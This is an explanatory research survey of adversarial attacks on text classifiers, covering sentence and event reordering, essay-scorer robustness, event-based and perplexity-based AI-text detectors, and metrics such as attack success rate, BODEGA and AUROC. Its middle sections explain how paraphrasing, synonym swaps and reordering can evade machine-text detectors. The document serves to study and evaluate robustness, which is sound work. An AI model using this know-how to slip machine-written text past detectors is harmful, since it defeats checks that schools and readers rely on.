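Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson developed in the 1980s, describes such connections as a tree. According to *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024), the leaves are short units, usually clauses, and the branches join them into larger and larger spans. A span that carries essential information is a nucleus, and one that only supports a nucleus is a satellite. Each connection has a label for its relation, and *Disco-RAG* (2026) gives elaboration, causality and contrast as examples. An analyst might treat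 "We will go back" as a nucleus and "The main course was wonderful" as the satellite that gives the reason. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated news articles, uses a simpler scheme. According to *Discourse Features Enhance Detection of Document-Level Machine-Generated Content* (2024), it records pairs of text spans and the relation between them.

An event sequence keeps only what happens and leaves out most of this structure. An event's trigger is the word that most clearly signals it, and its type is the category it belongs to. In "The director quit on Wednesday", the trigger is "quit" and the type is the end of a job. A simple event sequence for the restaurant review is *book, come, apologise, replace, go*.

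The order in which a writer tells events often matches the order in which they happened, but it doesn't have to. For example, "The manager replaced the soup, which had come cold" puts the second event first without confusing readers.

### Putting the cold soup last

The table shows five discourse operations on the restaurant review.

| Operation | Result | How it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering sentences | "The main course was wonderful. We booked a table for eight." | Odd, but still positive |
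| Telling events out of time order | "The manager replaced the soup, which had come cold." | Same events in the same order |
| Swapping a connective | "Earlier the manager apologised and replaced it." ("Earlier" replaces "Then") | The apology now comes before the problem |
| Breaking a pronoun's reference | "We booked a table for eight. Then the manager apologised and replaced it." | The manager seems to have replaced the table |
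| Changing the last event | "We will go back. The waiter was slow and the soup came cold." | The review ends with a complaint |

Moving the second sentence of the review to the end combines several of these:

> We booked a table for eight. Then the manager apologised and replaced it. The main course was wonderful. We will go back. The waiter was slow and the soup came cold.

This version contains every word of the original. In the original, the manager put the problem right, but here nobody does. Some readers would treat the last sentence as an afterthought and call the review positive, since the diner plans to return. Others would conclude that the kitchen sent out cold soup after the manager had already apologised for something else, and call the review negative.

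If most readers did so, the correct label would have changed, and the text would not be an adversarial example. A classifier that still labelled it "positive" would be wrong.

An attacker who wants to keep the label can change the order in which a text reports events without changing the order in which they happened: "We will go back. The main course was wonderful. The waiter had been slow and the soup had come cold, but the manager had apologised and replaced it." The verb forms and the word "but" now convey what the order of the sentences conveyed before.

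### Which classifiers respond to order

A classifier that adds up one weight per word gives the same score to all 120 orders of the review's five sentences. Classifiers built on BERT can use word order, but in the scrambling experiments, sentiment classifiers still gave most texts the same label when the words were in random order. Moving whole sentences disturbs a text less, so it will probably change even fewer labels.

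Order matters much more when a text exceeds the classifier's input limit. For example, a review might have 500 tokens of praise followed by 200 tokens of minor complaints. If a BERT classifier uses only the first 512 tokens, its input is almost all praise. If the attacker moves the complaints to the front, the input becomes 200 tokens of complaints and 312 of praise, which may be enough to change the label, even though a human reader still sees the whole review.

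Developers deliberately train some other classifiers to respond to order, such as programs that grade essays or judge coherence. These are hard to attack by reordering, because a new order can also change the correct label, as in the soup example. This problem doesn't arise with AI-text detectors, because a machine-written story is still machine-written in any order.

### Shuffled essays

Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, tested whether an essay scorer can detect incoherent essays. They took the high-scoring essays from a public collection of 12,976 school essays and shuffled the sentences of each in ten different ways. Since the shuffled versions deserve lower marks, a good scorer should rank each original above them.

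The scorer, one of the best designs at the time, was an LSTM that averages the vectors of all the words in an essay. It ranked the original higher in only 43% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The averaging probably explains much of this result, because a sentence contributes similar vectors to the average wherever it appears.

Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe then built a model that judges coherence alone. It looks at three neighbouring sentences at a time, gives each group a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores:

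coherence = (1/T) Σ sⱼ,

where T is the number of groups. The restaurant review has three groups, starting at the first, second and third sentences. If they scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the coherence of the review would be 0.7. An earlier model by other researchers multiplied the scores, which would give 0.29 here and lets one bad group ruin a whole essay.

Finally, they trained a joint model that gives each essay a mark and a coherence score. If the mark exceeds the coherence score by more than a set amount, the model flags the essay and gives it zero. The table reports agreement with human markers as quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

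| Model | Agreement with human markers | Original ranked above its own shuffled versions | Original ranked above any shuffled essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM scorer | 0.739 | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| Coherence model | – | 94.6% | 68.9% |
| Scorer and coherence model, vectors combined | 0.719 | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| Joint model | 0.724 | 77.0% | 77.7% |

The last column is closer to real use, because an examiner never has both the original and the shuffled version of an essay. The coherence model's accuracy falls by more than 25 percentage points there, while the joint model's stays the same. The joint model mistakenly flagged fewer than 0.4% of the real essays.

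When Farag and colleagues gave the shuffled training essays a mark of zero, the model predicted too many zeros, and its agreement with human markers fell to 0.449. They got better results by training the model to give each shuffled essay its original mark but a coherence score of zero.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, ran similar tests on five scorers. One shuffled essay, about a cyclist, begins with "Another reason is because the road turned into hills", before the student has given a first reason. In a survey of 200 participants, 68.6% of raters gave shuffled essays a lower mark than the originals and 14.5% gave them a higher one, with an average drop of 24.2%. These figures contradict the paper's statement that all the raters marked the altered essays down.

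Three of the five scorers raised the marks of more than half of the essays that Kabra and colleagues had altered by shuffling sentences, adding grammatical errors or substituting unsuitable synonyms. The researchers call this overstability. Agreement with human markers does not reveal the problem, because it is normally measured on ordinary essays, which rarely have their sentences in random order.

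The two studies disagree about the LSTM scorer, which has the same design in both. Kabra and colleagues found that it lowered the marks of 89% of altered essays and called it the best of the five, while Farag and colleagues found it worse than guessing. The 89% covers all three kinds of alteration, and Farag and colleagues used only essays with high marks, but neither difference clearly explains so large a gap.

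A student gains nothing by shuffling a good essay, but a scorer that ignores order could also reward good sentences that do not form an argument. Farag and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which writing experts got undeservedly high marks from an earlier scorer, e-Rater, most notably by repeating a few well-written paragraphs.

### What coherence models miss

A coherence model might be able to filter out texts whose order an attacker has changed before they reach a classifier. Farag and colleagues (2020) tested eight such models, trained to tell *Wall Street Journal* articles from shuffled versions. The models then had to choose between a normal pair of sentences and a damaged one. Some pairs came from the openings of 1,871 short stories, and others from 30 pairs of news sentences that the researchers altered by hand.

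The table lists the model that did best overall separately from the other seven. That model averages the BERT vectors of the words in each sentence and compares neighbouring sentences. Guessing would give 50%.

| Damage | Best model overall | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled news articles | 97.1% | 74.1–96.1% |
| Two story sentences swapped | 75.4% | 69.3–84.6% |
| Second story sentence from another story | 71.0% | 48.5–54.5% |
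| Two news sentences swapped | 86.6% | 80.0–93.3% |
| News sentences swapped, with a linking phrase added | 93.3% | 76.6–96.6% |
| Wrong pronoun in the second news sentence | 76.6% | 53.3–70.0% |

In one of the news pairs, the first sentence mentions a government paper and the second begins "It found". Changing "It" to "He" leaves the pronoun with nobody to refer to, but most of the models barely responded to such changes. They did better with swapped sentences, even when the researchers added a phrase such as "More specifically" at the start to make it less obvious that the text now began with a pronoun.

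The models seem to have learned which grammatical patterns usually follow one another, and much less about what the sentences mean. A text can keep these patterns even when it switches to another story. More training on such pairs raised the best model to 94.8%, about the same as the two people who did a sample of the task, but no other model got above 69%. The results for news sentences are imprecise because each is based on only 30 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

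This kind of filter would therefore catch many crude shuffles but miss an edit that breaks a reference. It would also flag some honest writing, because people sometimes tell stories out of order.

### Moving paragraphs and repairing references

Reordering a text is less likely to change its correct label when the task is to identify what the text is about. *Transformer-based Models for Long-Form Document Matching* (Jha, Samavedhi and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that decide whether two long documents are relevant to each other. Two research papers counted as relevant if one cited the other, and reordering their paragraphs does not change that.

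Jha and colleagues cut documents into blocks of 512 tokens and shuffled the blocks before training. This clearly reduced the accuracy of three classifiers built on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but hardly changed the accuracy of three simpler networks.

BERT's input limit may explain part of its drop in accuracy. The research papers averaged almost 5,400 tokens, and BERT processed only the first 512, so shuffling replaced the informative opening of each paper with a random passage. But SMITH, a transformer that can process over 8,000 tokens, lost accuracy too. Because the shuffling came before training, the experiment shows that these classifiers learn from position, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool a trained one.

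Shuffling the sentences of a shorter text can make a pronoun refer to the wrong thing, as with the soup and the table in the review. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of text alterations for training and testing language programs, includes a sentence shuffler that first tries to replace each pronoun with the thing it refers to. The third sentence of the review would become "Then the manager apologised and replaced the soup", which still refers to the soup wherever the sentence is moved.

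The repair is only partial. "Then" still refers to whatever now comes before it. "We will go back" leaves out the destination, and *NL-Augmenter* mentions that the program cannot handle such omissions. The program also cannot handle stories, because their meaning depends on the order of events.

### Detecting machine text by its events

Paraphrasing easily disrupts AI-text detectors that rely on word probabilities, so some researchers have looked for signs of machine writing in the structure of a text, which they hope paraphrasing will not change.

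Kim and colleagues proposed one such method in 2024, based on discourse motifs, small patterns that recur in RST trees. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) also compared the discourse structure of human and machine texts, and concluded that language models do not reproduce the structural complexity of human writing.

However, RST trees are an unreliable basis for a detector. Chistova (2024), in *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures*, points out that the theory allows more than one tree for the same text and that parsers treat similar structures inconsistently. Texts that make the same argument in different words can also have different trees. A paraphrase could therefore change the motifs unintentionally.

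Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, use event sequences instead. Their detector works as follows:

1. A program extracts the event triggers from a text, in order.
2. A small language model, trained only on event sequences from human texts, estimates how likely that sequence is.
3. The detector computes the perplexity of the sequence, and a higher value counts as evidence of machine writing.

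This is the same perplexity that attackers use to check whether a sentence is fluent, but applied to events instead of words.

Tian and colleagues tested the detector on film synopses, news articles and the introductions of research papers, and on versions written by GPT-4 and Llama 3. To make detection harder, they had the models write an outline, expand it and revise the result. In one attack on these texts, they replaced 40% of adjectives and adverbs and 20% of verbs with synonyms, and in another they paraphrased 40% of the sentences. The table gives the AUROC of the event detector and of Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT. An asterisk means that the detector rated the machine texts as more human than the human ones.

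| Texts | Detector | Before | After synonyms | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.53 | 0.73* | 0.65* |
| Film synopses | Events | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| News | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.73 | 0.62* | 0.53 |
| News | Events | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Research papers | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.80 | 0.73* | 0.52 |
| Research papers | Events | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks left most verbs and sentences unchanged, and the attacker chose the changes at random, without querying the detector. The event detector withstood this light rewriting, but it was not tested against a search for the most damaging edits.

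The event detector also does worse than Fast-DetectGPT on some kinds of text. When the models wrote directly from a prompt with little randomness, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 in all three fields, while the event detector scored 0.94, 0.80 and 0.61. The event detector is also less reliable on short texts because they contain few events. On research papers cut to 128 tokens, it scored 0.55, close to chance.

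Tian and colleagues also shuffled the events to measure how much of the detector's success comes from their order. They measured this on a mixture of all the machine texts.

| Input to the detector | Film synopses | News | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in shuffled order | 0.953 | 0.801 | 0.744 |
| Events in original order | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.768 |

The detector can identify machine-written film synopses almost entirely from their choice of events, while order matters much more for news. An attacker who only rearranged the events of a synopsis would therefore leave most of the evidence in place. Random rearrangement could even make the text easier to detect, since the detector treats unlikely sequences as signs of a machine. The attacker would need to find an order that a human writer would have used.

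### A failed test of the event detector

More recently, Creanga and Dinu (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*. They tested a version of the event detector on texts from WikiHow, Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and PeerRead, a collection of peer reviews. The detector's best AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.577, on WikiHow. It scored below 0.5 on the other four sources.

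They also had Mistral-7B, a small language model, rewrite machine-generated texts three times to make them sound more human. By their count, this changed 87% of the events. A detector built on RoBERTa still identified 95% of the rewritten texts.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the papers define an event. Creanga and Dinu counted every verb that a grammar program found, while Tian and colleagues used a program made for extracting events. When Tian and colleagues tried verbs instead, their average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.74. On news it fell from 0.91 to 0.64, not far above Creanga and Dinu's best result.

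The texts differed as well. Synopses and news articles tell stories, whereas technical writing often expresses actions as nouns, such as "analysis" instead of "analyse". Most of Creanga and Dinu's machine texts came from Bloomz, an older model than GPT-4 or Llama 3. But Tian and colleagues got 0.78 on research papers even with verbs, against 0.385 for Creanga and Dinu's arXiv texts. The use of verbs therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

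The 87% figure does not show that paraphrasing defeats the event detector, because it comes from comparing the events in a text before and after rewriting. The detector does not use the earlier version. It checks only whether the events it finds are typical of human writing, and a rewritten sequence can be just as untypical as the original. Creanga and Dinu would have had to measure the detector's accuracy on the rewritten texts to show that the attack works.

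The RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of rewritten machine texts, but at the same threshold it also flagged 76.3% of formal texts by human writers. It thus flagged the rewritten machine texts only about 1.25 times as often as the formal human ones. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold until these false alarms disappeared, the detector caught 1.2% of machine texts. This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 1.000 that they report for the same detector on arXiv texts, because such an AUC would mean that some threshold separates human and machine texts there almost perfectly.

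Creanga and Dinu explain the 95% by arguing that rewriting made the texts more varied and so easier to detect. The share of distinct verbs rose from 77% to 92%, compared with 57% in human texts. However, the rewritten texts averaged only 18 verbs, compared with about 50 in the machine texts and about 62 in the human texts. A shorter text has fewer chances to repeat a verb, so some of the increase may be due to length alone.

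### Measuring a change of order

Creanga and Dinu measured the change in events with the Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of verbs before and after rewriting. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. They give two values for the effect of rewriting with Mistral, 0.131 and 0.067, without explaining the difference.

Shortening a text lowers J even if every remaining verb comes from the original. On the averages above, a machine text had about 38 different verbs and its rewritten version about 17, so J could not exceed 17/38, or 0.45. With J at 0.067, about three or four of the 17 verbs would come from the original. Many of the new verbs may still describe the same events. In one of Creanga and Dinu's examples, "analyze" and "discover" became "examine" and "reveal".

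A set also has no order, so the Jaccard similarity cannot detect any of the rearrangements in this section. Kendall's tau can detect them because it depends on how many pairs of events keep their order. DIPPER's developers used it to measure the order of content. Here are both measures for the restaurant review.

| Change | Events | Jaccard | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | book, come, apologise, replace, go | 1 | 1 |
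| Soup sentence moved to the end | book, apologise, replace, go, come | 1 | 0.4 |
| New verbs in the same order | reserve, arrive, regret, swap, return | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, "come" has moved past three of the other events, so three of the ten pairs are in the opposite order and τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The Jaccard similarity for this version is 1, the highest possible score, although this is the version whose label may have changed. In the third row, the same things happen in the same order, but the Jaccard similarity is 0, the lowest possible score.

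To compute Kendall's tau, someone first has to match the events in one text with those in the other, such as "book" with "reserve" and "come" with "arrive". The calculation leaves out events that have no match, so a useful evaluation would report both the share of events that still have a match and the order of those that do.

### Searching for a damaging order

None of the studies in this section searched for the most harmful order of events, the way attacks on words search for the most harmful replacement. The essay and document studies shuffled texts at random, the tests of coherence models used random or fixed changes, and Tian and colleagues shuffled events to see how much their detector depended on order. Random changes can greatly understate a weakness. For example, TextFooler did far less damage to BERT when it replaced words at random positions.

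An attacker would have few orders to choose from in a short text. The restaurant review has 120 possible orders. Keeping the soup sentence directly before the sentence with "it" leaves 24, and also keeping the booking at the start leaves 6. A text of ten sentences has over 3.6 million orders before any such restrictions, so longer texts give an attacker many more orders to try.

The search would also have to reject orders that change the correct label. Sentence encoders and word-overlap measures are poor at detecting these changes because the reordered text contains the same words. For sentiment, people would have to read the reordered texts to check the label. A test on AI-text detectors would be easier to interpret because reordering does not change who wrote the text, but readers would still have to check that the story makes sense.

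## Scoring an attack

Suppose a victim classifier labels 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack then changes the label of 640 of those 920. The two standard measures are

attack success rate = flipped / correct before the attack = 640 / 920 = 69.6%

accuracy under attack = (correct before the attack − flipped) / all texts = (920 − 640) / 1,000 = 28.0%.

Accuracy under attack also equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.92 × 0.304. The table compares this classifier, A, with two others. The third classifier labels every review "positive", which is correct for half of them.

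| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 920 | 700 | 500 |
| Flipped | 640 | 420 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 69.6% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 28.0% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| "Success rate" with earlier errors included | 72.0% | 72.0% | 50.0% |

Classifiers A and B have the same accuracy under attack, although the attack succeeded more often against A. The third classifier has higher accuracy under attack and a lower attack success rate than both, because its output doesn't depend on its input. Readers can tell that it is useless only from its original accuracy, so a paper should report that figure too.

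The success rate must exclude texts that the classifier already mislabels, as the last row shows. Counting A's 80 original errors as successes gives (640 + 80) / 1,000, or 72.0%, which includes mistakes the attack did not cause. Under this count, an attack that caused no errors would still score 50% against the third classifier.

Not every benchmark follows this rule. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Its untargeted tests count any change of label as a success, even from wrong to correct. Its targeted tests avoid this problem by using only harmful texts that the classifier had correctly labelled as harmful.

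A success rate p measured on n texts has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 69.6% on 920 texts, that is 3 percentage points either way. On 100 texts it would be 9 points, which is more than the difference in success rate between many published attacks.

### Queries and edits

The usual measure of an attack's efficiency is the average number of queries per text. One paper may average over all texts and another over successful attacks only, which usually gives a lower number because failed attacks tend to run longest. The count also leaves out preparation, such as building a dictionary of replacements. A program that resubmits texts it has already tried would need more queries for the same search than one that stores and reuses the classifier's outputs, as the TextAttack library does. Morris and colleagues report that this reuse made one genetic attack five times faster.

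The simplest measure of change is the share of words that differ. It works for one-to-one replacements, but insertions and deletions require the edit distance. To compute it for texts a and b, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of a and the first j words of b. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if word i of a equals word j of b, and 1 otherwise. The three options are a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The calculation starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Dividing the result by the length of the longer text and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

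Here is the edit distance for four changes to the restaurant review.

| Change | Word edits | Similarity | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" replaces "wonderful" | 1 | 0.97 | None |
| "We will not go back" | 1 | 0.97 | Reverses the verdict |
| "The manager said sorry and brought us a fresh bowl" | 8 | 0.76 | None |
| Soup sentence moved to the end | 18 | 0.42 | May change the verdict |

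Inserting "not" adds no more to the edit distance than swapping in a harmless synonym. Moving a sentence adds a lot to the distance because the calculation deletes the sentence in one place and inserts it in another.

### Similarity, fluency and grammar

The sentence-encoder cosine barely changes when an attack alters one word of a long text, even when that word is "not". Encoders also differ in quality, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean the same thing for any two of them. Morris and colleagues cite results on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, where TextFooler's encoder had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings and a version of BERT trained for the task had 0.87.

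BERTScore compares texts word by word. Each word gets a vector from BERT that depends on its context, and the calculation pairs it with the most similar word in the other text:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

P = (1/|x′|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

R falls when the altered text omits something, and P falls when it adds something. However, words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. If "dreadful" replaced "wonderful" in the restaurant review, the cosine between their vectors was 0.6, and the other 30 words still matched perfectly, R would be (30 + 0.6)/31, or 0.99.

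Perplexity also misses the inserted "not", because "We will not go back" is about as fluent as the original sentence. Perplexities from different language models are not comparable.

A grammar checker can count the errors an attack adds to a text. Morris and colleagues ran the checker LanguageTool on altered reviews and found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "to" followed by the wrong verb form, as in "to knew", occurred twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered versions. But a text can be grammatical and still sound very odd, as when TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

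### Matching the measure to the level

Edit counts suit word-level attacks, especially together with a check on each replacement. For a rewritten sentence, a better test is whether each version follows from the other. An entailment classifier can estimate both probabilities, and the lower one gives the score:

E(x, x′) = min{ p(x entails x′), p(x′ entails x) }

If "Then the manager apologised and replaced it" becomes "The manager apologised", the old sentence entails the new one, but not the reverse, because the new one omits the replacement. If it becomes "The manager apologised at once and replaced it", the new sentence adds a detail, so the old one doesn't entail it. A one-way test would miss one of these changes. The entailment classifier can also make mistakes, as TextFooler and the scrambling experiments showed.

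For a paragraph, an evaluator can list the separate statements in each version and compute

coverage = original statements still present / original statements

support = new statements found in the original / new statements.

The restaurant review makes about seven statements: the booking for eight, the slow waiter, the cold soup, the apology, the replacement, the good main course and the plan to return. A rewrite that drops the apology and adds a remark about the building scores 6/7 on both coverage and support. An attack that only adds sentences always has full coverage, so the evaluator has to check support and read the added sentences.

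Neither figure depends on order, so an evaluator scoring changes to an event sequence also needs Kendall's tau and the share of events that still have a match.

### The BODEGA score

Most evaluations set a minimum similarity and then measure how often the attack succeeds. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion point out that nobody knows where to put the minimum for a task like theirs, since it is unclear how many words of a news article can change before it loses its credibility. BODEGA instead counts only the successful attacks and scores how similar each text is to the original:

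BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the attack changed the label and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score is one minus the ratio of the edit distance, in characters, to the length of the longer text. The final result is the average over all texts, including those where the attack failed.

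Suppose a synonym attack flips a label, with a semantic score of 0.70 and a character score of 0.95. Its BODEGA score is 1 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.67, where the 1 stands for the flipped label. A paraphrase that also flips the label might keep the meaning better, with a semantic score of 0.90, but share only half its characters with the original. It would score 1 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. If the synonym attack scored 0.67 on 60 of 100 texts and failed on the rest, its average would be 0.40.

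Which attack ranks first can depend on the character score, as in Przybyła and colleagues' tests of TREPAT, which breaks a language model's rephrasings into small changes. The table shows their results for propaganda detection, with BERT as the victim and 50 queries per text. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the success rate multiplied by the semantic score.

| Attack | Labels changed | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score | Without character score |
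|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| TREPAT | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.231 | 0.276 |
| Whole rephrasings | 56.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.156 | 0.302 |

Whole rephrasings rank last on the BODEGA score but first when the character term is removed. That term lowers the score of any attack that works by rewriting, even if every rewrite is faithful. Ranking first without it does not make whole rephrasings the best attack, because their semantic score of 0.54 is poor.

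The similarity terms do give some useless attacks a low score. The original BODEGA experiments used SCPN, the network that paraphrases sentences to fit a grammatical template, on whole news articles. It changed the classifier's label for 82% of them, the second-highest rate of eight attacks. But its semantic score was 0.09 and its character score 0.02, so its BODEGA score rounded to 0.00. Without the character term, the score would still have been only 0.07.

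Przybyła and colleagues included the character score because some attacks swap letters for look-alike symbols, which a reader may hardly notice. They suggest weighting the terms differently for different kinds of text, but setting those weights would require studying which changes readers accept.

The semantic score also fails to account for sentence order. BLEURT rates single sentences, so BODEGA pairs each sentence of the original with the most similar one in the altered text and averages the ratings. If an attacker only moves sentences around, each one should be paired with its exact copy and get a nearly perfect rating, even if the new order changes the story. The character score would fall, but it would fall just as much for a harmless reordering.

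Even a high score on both terms doesn't guarantee that the text kept its meaning. In what Przybyła and colleagues present as a good adversarial example, BERT-Attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The sentence is probably still propaganda, so the label holds, but the "hysteria" is now a reason for the writer's conclusion instead of an obstacle to it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports a BODEGA score of 0.82 for BeamAttack on fact-checking texts with RoBERTa as the victim. Human judges in the shared task rated a set of BeamAttack texts, nearly all from this combination of task and victim, and found that only 7% had kept their meaning.

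### Scoring attacks on detectors

If a detector gives m machine texts the scores sᵢ and n human texts the scores tⱼ, then

AUROC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(sᵢ, tⱼ),

where h is 1 if sᵢ is higher than tⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that no school would use because they accuse too many honest students. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate α uses only one threshold, τ_α, the lowest at which the detector flags no more than a share α of human texts:

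detection rate at α = share of machine texts with a score above τ_α.

Suppose a detector gives five human texts scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four machine texts scores between 0.92 and 0.98. The AUROC is 1, and flagging every text that scores above 0.9 catches all four machine texts with no false positives. After a paraphrasing attack, the machine texts score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each still scores higher than four of the five human texts, so the AUROC falls only to 16/20, or 0.80, but the detector catches none of them at the 0.9 threshold.

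An evaluation should therefore report the detection rate before and after the attack at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. This requires many human texts, since with only 200 the threshold depends on the two or three with the highest scores. The human texts should also resemble those the detector will be used on. A threshold set on news articles may flag far more than 1% of human-written formal reports. An evaluator should not move the threshold after seeing the attacked texts, because that would also change the false-positive rate.

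An AUROC below 0.5 is good for an attacker as long as the threshold stays in place, but a developer who noticed it could reverse the scores.

### How a looser constraint raises the success rate

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and changed only its constraints. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between a word and its replacement and to 0.98 between the encoded sentences, using human ratings to help choose both values. They also rejected any replacement that added a grammatical error. They then removed the three constraints one at a time. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

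| Constraints | Full film reviews | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three strict constraints | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Strict, without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Strict, without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

On Yelp reviews, the same search against the same kind of classifier succeeds on 93.2% or 5.3% of texts, depending on the constraints. The word similarity threshold matters most. Without it, the attack on full film reviews succeeds slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence similarity threshold still at 0.98. This is further evidence that a sentence encoder accepts many replacements that would be rejected by comparing the original word with its replacement.

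The strict figures are not the true success rates either, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 also excludes good synonyms, and a better search might find adversarial examples that TextFooler's misses. Reporting the success rate at several thresholds would be more informative, because it would show how quickly the rate falls as the constraints tighten.

### A fair comparison

Two attacks should be compared under the same constraints, measured with the same encoder, and with the same query budget. The budget matters because attacks under identical constraints can use very different numbers of queries. Morris and colleagues ran the searches of TextFooler and GeneticAttack under identical constraints on film-review sentences. With TextFooler's original constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of texts using about 3,226 queries per text, while TextFooler's succeeded on 91.1%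 using 77. Under the strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% using 4,432 queries, and TextFooler's on 10.6% using 27. Whether the extra successes are worth over 40 times as many queries depends on what a query costs the attacker.

The query budget can also reverse a result. BERT-Attack changed BERT's label on 96% of BODEGA's hyperpartisan news articles with unlimited queries, but on none with 50. Comparing attacks at several budgets, such as 50, 500 and 5,000 queries, would show how many queries each one needs to start working.

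An experiment that tests a defence should let the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it. Running an old set of adversarial examples through a newly defended classifier measures only whether those texts still work. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system, for example, looked much stronger until they varied the attack. If the defence is a filter that simplifies or corrects each text before classification, the attacker should test candidates on the filter and classifier together.

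Transfer needs a separate figure. If S is the set of texts that fooled the first classifier and whose originals the second classifier labels correctly, then

transfer rate = texts in S that also fool the second classifier / texts in S.

When a table compares one attack's transfer rate with another's direct success rate, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from the method or from the attacker's access to the classifier. The comparison of word-level and rewriting attacks on fact-checking pipelines had this flaw.

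Chance also affects an attack's score. Genetic and swarm searches make random choices, language models sample their rewrites, and two BERT classifiers trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. The evaluator should repeat the attack with several random seeds, preferably on several trained copies of the victim, and report the spread along with the average.

Finally, people need to check whether a random sample of the successful texts kept their original labels. If 80 out of 100 did, the success rate in the opening example falls from 69.6% to about 640 × 0.80 / 920, or 55.7%. The sample must not consist of the most convincing examples, because readers can infer little about the rest from them.

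### What the toolkits standardise

TextAttack makes the first of these conditions easier to meet, because a researcher can change the search without changing the constraints. It includes 82 trained classifiers, so different groups can attack the same one. It also counts results the same way each time. In an example from TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a character-level attack starts with 200 texts, skips the 43 that the classifier already mislabels, and changes the classifier's label for 128 of the other 157. The program reports a success rate of 81.5% and an accuracy under attack of 14.5%.

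But its ready-made attacks keep the constraints of the original papers. TextFooler's changes have to pass all its usual filters, while PWWS and the particle swarm attack only have to leave function words unchanged, so comparing the three with their default settings is not fair.

OpenAttack, which Zeng and colleagues released in 2021, provides 15 attacks. Goyal and colleagues present it as an improvement on TextAttack because it includes sentence-level attacks, supports Chinese and can run several processes at once. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) lists much the same advantages. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes OpenAttack's architecture as more flexible than TextAttack's stricter one. BODEGA builds on OpenAttack and adds its own datasets, classifiers and score. Attacks with the same name can still differ between tools. For example, BODEGA runs BERT-Attack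 without the step that replaces words BERT has split into pieces, because that step is too slow on long texts.

Both libraries help researchers compare attacks. A developer, however, needs to know how robust one particular classifier is, and the success rate of a single attack is a poor measure of that. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) propose testing the classifier on eight kinds of change and reporting a score for each. Three alter characters (typos, look-alike letters and sound-alike spellings), three alter words (synonyms, words that fit the context and different inflections), and two alter sentences (new syntax and irrelevant additions such as "True is not False"). Their toolkit, RobTest, labels each kind as typical of ordinary users, malicious users or both.

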